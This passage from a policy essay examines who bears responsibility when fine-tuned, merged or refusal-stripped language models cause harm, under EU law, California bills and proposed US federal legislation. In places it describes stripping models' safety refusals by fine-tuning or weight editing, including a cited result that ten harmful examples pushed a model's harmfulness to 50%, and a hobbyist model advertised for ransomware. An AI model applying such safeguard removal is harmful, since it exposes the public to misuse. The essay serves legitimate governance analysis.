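If the company runs the same fine-tune on open weights, the transcripts and the missed call could be identical, but the company has more duties. It has to run the general tests, filter the requests and, if needed, withdraw the model, because nobody else can. If it lacks the skill, its mistake was choosing to run the model alone. The objection to the developer's argument from lost control also applies to the company, because taking over the weights was also a control action with foreseeable results. The developer remains responsible for what it disclosed at release. If its model card contains no safety results, as with Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3, it has made the company's job harder than necessary.

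The hobbyist's case differs because only the stranger can control the model, and the stranger wants to do harm. Giving the stranger a duty would prevent nothing, although the stranger deserves most of the blame. Any useful duty has to apply earlier, when the developer releases the weights, the hobbyist publishes the altered model or the hub distributes it. The hobbyist removed the refusals on purpose, so he or she cannot claim not to have known they were missing.

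A better defence is that anyone could have made the same model in a few minutes, so this copy made no difference. That may be true of each person who uploads a small altered model, but together they have made thousands of such models easy to get. The defence is weaker for the largest models, which few people can alter. Blame also depends on how the hobbyist published the model. Sharing it with security researchers after checking who they are is easier to defend than advertising it publicly as a source of working ransomware.

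The merged model presents the hardest question of cause. Suppose somebody averages the weights of five models:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(W_1 + W_2 + W_3 + W_4 + W_5)$$

In tests, the merged model produces advice that patients should stop taking their medicine, but none of its five ancestors does. An investigator could leave out one ancestor at a time and merge the other four. If the fault survives every omission, no single ancestor was necessary for it, and if it disappears each time, all five were. Neither result singles out one ancestor as responsible. The test is also imperfect because leaving out one model raises each of the others' shares from a fifth to a quarter. The investigator could test all 25 smaller merges of two, three or four models, but only with access to all five sets of weights.

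Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy of conventional supply chains. A manufacturer can often replace a faulty part without changing the rest of the product. Nobody can repair a merged model this way if the fault exists only in the combination of its components.

Matthias's responsibility gap is plausible here as a claim about blame, since perhaps nobody could have predicted the fault, but responsibility for testing can still be assigned. The person who merged the models was the first who could test the combination, and anyone who puts it into use can test it for that use. The publishers of the five ancestor models may never have heard of the merge, so their duty is to describe their own models truthfully. If one of them hid that its model had no refusals, it would bear much of the blame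 for a resulting harm. If whoever merged the models is known only by a username and published no test results, a clinic that wants to use the merged model has to do all the testing itself or choose another model.

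## How the law divides duties between developer and modifier

Regulators and courts have to work from legal texts, which shift duties from a developer to a modifier only when a defined event occurs. They can't assign a duty to whichever company is best able to carry it out, as engineers can. In European Union law, that event may be heavy use of computing power, a new purpose for a system or a new hazard in a product. American law on advanced AI mostly places duties on the largest developers and leaves modifiers subject to the ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

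### The EU's one-third rule for models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats general-purpose AI models separately from the AI systems built with them. In the clinic company's case, the downloaded language model is the model, and the phone service that joins it to telephone software is the system. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

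Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the provider must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

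The Act does not settle when a fine-tune creates a new model with a new provider, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer this question by treating a modifier as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the computing that went into the original model.

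A common estimate of training computing is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, counting repeats. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Suppose the clinic company tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on its 5,000 transcripts. If each transcript has 1,000 tokens and the company trains for three epochs, the model processes 15 million tokens:

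$$C \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{6}) = 6.3 \times 10^{18}$$

If the developer used 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company's fine-tune used about 1/530,000 of that. It would need about 2.6 billion transcripts to cross the threshold.

If a modifier does not know how much computing the developer used, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower figure is about 5,300 times the clinic's total. The Commission's April 2025 draft set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²¹ operations for ordinary models. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) reports that no publicly available model met that threshold at the time.

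A modifier that crosses the threshold has fairly few obligations. Under recital 109 of the Act, they should be "limited to that modification or fine-tuning". In practice, the European Commission expects the modifier to document its changes and the new training data. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

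### Whether computing tracks behaviour

A company can estimate computing before training, and a regulator can check the estimate against hardware records and bills. But computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues raised a small Llama model's harmfulness rate to 50% with ten examples. If training on those examples came to 10,000 tokens in total, it took about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Meta trained the original model on two trillion tokens, so one third of the computing for that training is about 2.8 × 10²² operations, or 67 million times as much.

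Other alterations use even less computing. Merging models and editing weights to remove refusals involve no training. Distillation complicates the measure in another way, because the student model benefits from computing that someone else used to train the teacher. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computing.

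Several successive modifiers could also each stay below the threshold. If five companies modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the computing that went into the original training, the final version has had as much further training as the developer first gave it, but none of the five has become a provider.

The rule makes more sense given the duties it triggers, which mainly concern documentation and copyright, where the quantity of new data is relevant. A company that trains on trillions of new tokens has far more to document than a clinic that trains on 5,000 transcripts. A rule meant to catch lost safeguards would have to be based on the model's behaviour instead, for example by requiring a modifier to repeat the developer's safety tests and report any decline beyond a set size. That would be harder to apply, since Fraser and colleagues found large differences between models that varied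 only in the random seed.

Below the one-third line, the original developer's duties are the main protection. The developer must tell companies that build AI systems about the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. The Commission's list does not include how well the model's refusals hold up after retraining, which the clinic company most needs to know. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt even from this documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk. The developer of any model with systemic risk must assess risks from its use as well as its development, so it could hardly ignore the effects of fine-tuning.

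### Article 25 and AI systems

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A phone line that determines whether a caller with chest pain reaches a nurse arguably belongs in this category, and it might also qualify as a medical device.

If the clinic company builds the phone system itself, it is the system's provider from the start, however little it changed the model. Article 25 covers companies that begin with someone else's system. A distributor, user or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

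- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

If the company buys a scheduling assistant for dental offices and retrains it to sort callers by urgency, it changes the system's purpose. If it instead buys a triage product and fine-tunes it on its own calls, the result depends on whether the fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification. To count, the change must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

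This test depends on a change's effects, so retraining on 15 million tokens could be enough to meet it. It also resembles Diemert and Weber's distinction between changes that engineers have shown in advance to be safe and those they have not. If the product's provider had assessed a limited kind of retraining, such as teaching the system the names of local clinics, a customer could carry it out without taking over as provider. But a company that thinks it is only changing the system's style may not test whether accuracy or human oversight has suffered, and so may not realise that it has become the provider.

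The new provider takes on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, the conformity assessment and monitoring in use. The first provider is no longer the provider of that system, but must "closely cooperate with new providers" and supply the necessary information and "reasonably expected technical access". This is close to the handover that Leveson wants designers to give maintainers. But a first provider does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave a careless modifier to meet all of the provider's duties without the first provider's help.

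Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to have a written agreement on the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. It is unclear how the clinic company would get such an agreement from a developer that has only published files for anyone to download.

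None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives both dates. The Act covers systems already in use before the relevant date only if their designs later change significantly. A clinic company that starts its phone line in early 2027 could therefore be exempt from these duties until it heavily retrains the system.

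### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but it does not provide compensation for the family of a caller who died. The family can seek compensation under EU Directive 2024/2853 on defective products, which covers software. They have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law.

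Under Article 8, anyone who "substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control" and then markets it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. If product safety rules already define a substantial modification, a court applies that definition. Otherwise, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard, "creates a new hazard or increases the level of risk".

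The clinic's fine-tune of an open-weight model probably meets both conditions, since it turns a general model into a triage tool that can miss heart attacks. The first condition gives developers a reason to write as little as possible about retraining. If a developer's risk assessment foresees such a fine-tune, the change is less likely to count as substantial, and the modifier is less likely to replace the developer as manufacturer. However, courts also consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it was defective, so a developer that ignored an obvious use could lose on that ground.

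Control has a broader meaning in the directive than in Ashby's conditions. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer performs it or "authorises or consents to" a third party performing it. In hosted fine-tuning, the developer runs the training itself, so the modification is within its control. The developer therefore cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the original model went on sale.

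The law is less clear for open-weight models. Licences such as GLM-5.3's expressly permit fine-tuning, and a claimant could argue that this permission is consent. But under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the connection of another component merely by making it technically possible, and a court could treat fine-tuning the same way. No court has decided whether a licence to fine-tune counts as consent. If it does, a developer could remain liable for harmful fine-tunes it has never seen, and its safest option would be a licence that forbids fine-tuning.

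A person who modifies a product has a defence if the defect concerns "a part of the product not affected by the modification". This is easy to apply to a bicycle whose original brakes fail after its owner fits a new motor. It is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because full fine-tuning can change every weight, and even a LoRA correction to a few layers influences everything that later layers compute. The clinic company could instead give both versions of the model the same scripted calls about chest pain, to try to show that the original failed in the same way. If the original transferred all thirty calls and the tuned model did not, the test would help the caller's family.

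The family might not need to prove the change of manufacturer, because a company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. That could cover the clinic's whole phone system. The model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, if it agreed to the component's integration. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves.

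The directive excludes free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity", so it normally does not cover a hobbyist who shares a tuned model for free. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service, and the courts have yet to rule on such a case. When a business builds non-commercial software into its own product, the business is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteer who wrote it. If the clinic company uses a free model, it could therefore have to pay all the compensation itself.

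A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview programme, reports that incidents involving AI agents have since revived the argument. In it, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies. One such gap is losses that product liability does not cover, such as a business's lost income after a tuned model gives it bad advice.

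### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, dealt with fine-tuned derivatives more directly than any current US law. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer's safety plan had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications. A modifier took over as developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

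The bill's dividing line was nearly the same fraction of its main threshold as the EU's one third, but the two have opposite effects. Below the EU's line, a fine-tune creates no new provider, and an ordinary model's developer has no duty to test other people's versions. Under SB 1047, every fine-tune below the line would have remained the original developer's concern, even one made by a stranger using ten harmful examples. However, the developer's duty to be able to shut a model down would not have extended to copies it did not control.

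*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay by an open-source developer, objected that the bill targeted models rather than applications. ChatGPT is an application, and GPT-4o was the model inside it at the time. On this view, the law should regulate the deployment of systems that people use, not the release of weights. This approach works well for the clinic, where the danger lies in what its phone line does, but less well for attackers, because they will not register their deployments with a regulator.

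Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is in force and requires much less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds this pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills have failed and more modest ones that match industry practice have become law.

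SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts both the original training and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The largest developers must also publish a plan for catastrophic risks, such as deployments that could cause more than fifty deaths or over a billion dollars of damage. But the law has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule on derivatives. A modifier has duties only if it uses enough computing of its own to qualify as a frontier developer, and the clinic company would fall short by a factor of about 16 million.

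Open-source developers won changes in California in 2026, but the best-documented example concerns age checks. A 2025 law, AB 1043, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to applications. Many versions of Linux have no central accounts and no company that could run such a service. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes the legislators' response, AB 1856, a bill to revise the law. The bill exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it, and clarifies that the duties do not fall on people who contribute components.

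An equivalent clause for AI models would exempt Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, since its licence allows all three activities. It would also exempt a version advertised for ransomware if the uploader used the same licence. Another company that has accounts and customers can take over age checks, but pre-release testing is harder to hand over because a company that gets the model after release is too late to do it.

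### Bills in Congress

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft federal Great American AI Act with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft closely follows the states' approach to safety plans, transparency reports and incident reporting. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned one part of the draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill.

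Under the FRONTIER Act, a substantial modification is something a developer does with its own model, such as "enabling a new fine-tuning capability for" or "releasing a model weight of" the model, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill therefore treats the decision to let others modify a model as a safety-relevant change in its own right. In STAMP's terms, it regulates the last control action the developer takes before losing control. A government official would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for which changes count.

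The bill is less clear about large modifiers. It counts the computing used in the original training run plus any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to retrain an open-weight model that took 9 × 10²⁵ to train. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the threshold, but the company supplied less than a fifth of it. The company is a frontier developer if the original run counts towards its total, but not if only its own computing counts. Even if it is one, it would have to publish a safety plan only if it had revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

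Penalties under the FRONTIER Act would reach $1 million per violation per day (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026).

Critics of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, claim that it would make developers liable for other people's later fine-tunes. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models, but not fine-tuning or liability for derivatives. The critics' claim remains unconfirmed, but an announcement cannot refute it, and the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's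 wording when they issued this one on November 19.

Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also let the government block a release, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53.

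| Law or bill | Effect on third-party fine-tunes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developer must consider derivatives before release | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | No duties for small modifiers | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights may require a new risk assessment | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits against developers | Proposed in October 2026 |
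| SAFE AI Act | Unknown until sponsors publish the bill | Outline released in November 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Government could block a release before anyone can modify the model | No published text as of mid-September 2026 |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any federal bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Until Congress acts, the dead caller's family would rely on state law. The family could sue the clinic company for negligence, and the company's failure to run the thirty scripted calls would be strong evidence. A product claim against the developer would be harder. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a widely used statement of American law, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". But some courts hold the maker responsible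 for a change it could foresee, and courts disagree about whether software is a product.

### Modifiers who are anonymous or abroad

These rules can be enforced against a modifier only if a regulator or claimant can find that person or company. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if they market a model or system there, and to foreign companies whose system's output is used in the EU. However, a regulator cannot collect a fine from someone it knows only by a username. It can ask a court to order the model hub to disclose an email address or payment record, but these may not identify an uploader who took care to hide.

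The law is easier to enforce against people who are easy to find. If the clinic company puts an anonymous uploader's merged model on its phones, the company is the provider of the phone system under the AI Act, and the caller's family can sue it. This liability gives the company a reason to reject a model with no named publisher and no test results. Where a product's manufacturer is outside the EU, the Product Liability Directive lets claimants pursue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. A distributor can become liable if it fails to name one of those parties, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. It is uncertain whether a hub that shares models for free is a distributor under the directive.

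These tools depend on businesses wanting to stay within the law, so they do little against someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital. Authorities can prosecute the attacker if they can identify and reach them, but a rule about fine-tuning adds almost nothing to existing laws against breaking into computers.

Export controls are similarly limited, because American export rules generally do not cover software or technology that its owner has already published for anyone to download. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the most powerful models' weights, but the rule left out open-weight models, and in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind it. Export law can stop a company from sending unpublished weights abroad, but it provides no practical way to recall weights that are already public.

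Controls on chips do not prevent ordinary fine-tuning either. At 40% of their top speed, eight Nvidia H100 chips would perform the clinic's 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations in about 33 minutes, and someone could rent that much computing for a small sum in many countries. Chip controls have more effect on modifiers who want to produce new abilities through a long programme of further training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

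The US also added Z.ai to its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts what American companies may send it. The listing did not stop Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3, or Americans from downloading and retraining the model. To prevent Americans from doing so, the government would need to restrict the use of foreign models inside the country, and this would mostly affect companies that comply with the law.

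### The dispute over developer liability

If regulators cannot reach many modifiers, they may turn to the developer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for states. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in property damage. A developer that releases weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative for five years after release. If a state had adopted the bill before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Z.ai could have been liable for such harm from the model's derivatives until August 2031.

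The institute compares advanced AI to activities that the common law treats as abnormally dangerous, where those who carry out the activity must pay for the harm it causes even if they took every reasonable precaution. It argues that a few companies profit from the risk, that victims and downstream businesses cannot absorb losses on this scale, and that developers use contracts to pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the models. The bill would cancel contract terms that make customers cover the developer's liability.

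A commentary on SB 1047 from the Institute for Law & AI defends strict liability because of the incentives it creates. It argues that developers who are liable only for breaking rules will focus on compliance, while those who must pay for any harm will focus on making the system safe. The commentary regards the effect on innovation as the strongest objection, and its response is that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

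The reply is weaker for open weights, because a developer that gives a model away receives little of the value it creates. Suppose a release would bring society $50 million in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so society gains $40 million on average. Under strict liability, a developer that earns $20 million by charging for access would still release the model, but one that gives away the weights and gains $2 million in publicity would not. The rule could also fail to deter a smaller company. If the company has $1 billion in total assets, it can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is only $1 million and it would release the weights for the same $2 million gain.

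The model bill also favors modifiers, because it imposes liability only on frontier developers. A hobbyist who removes an AI model's refusals, the hub that distributes the result and the clinic company would all be exempt, though other laws would still apply to them. This concentrates responsibility on companies that can pay, but it gives the hobbyist, who knows exactly which safeguard is being removed, no new reason to leave it in place.

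Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a July 2026 letter opposing broad rules on open models, according to Slater. They argued that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security, and asked for targeted measures against genuine risks. Masnick (2026) writes that Nvidia organised the letter after the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting such models. OpenAI and Google signed some days later, but Anthropic did not.

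The letter opposed restrictions on open weights, which are different from liability. But a long period of strict liability could have a similar effect, because a developer cannot reduce its exposure by withdrawing weights it has already published. Slater accepts that open-source developers should have obligations, but wants these to match each actor's actual knowledge and control, and objects to general duties to monitor and control what others do downstream. Many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

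The developer's knowledge and control were greatest just before release, so Slater's principle leaves room for a duty at that point. Under a negligence rule, a court would enforce that duty by asking whether the developer took reasonable care with what it could have found out. OpenAI could cite its worst-case tests of gpt-oss in its defense, but a developer that had released a powerful model without testing the effects of fine-tuning would have no such defense. Neither would normally pay damages for the clinic's missed call, since no reasonable test of a general model would have involved ten transcripts with a hidden transfer. The weakness of a negligence rule is that victims must prove what a careful developer would have done, even though the field has few standards and the developer holds most of the evidence.
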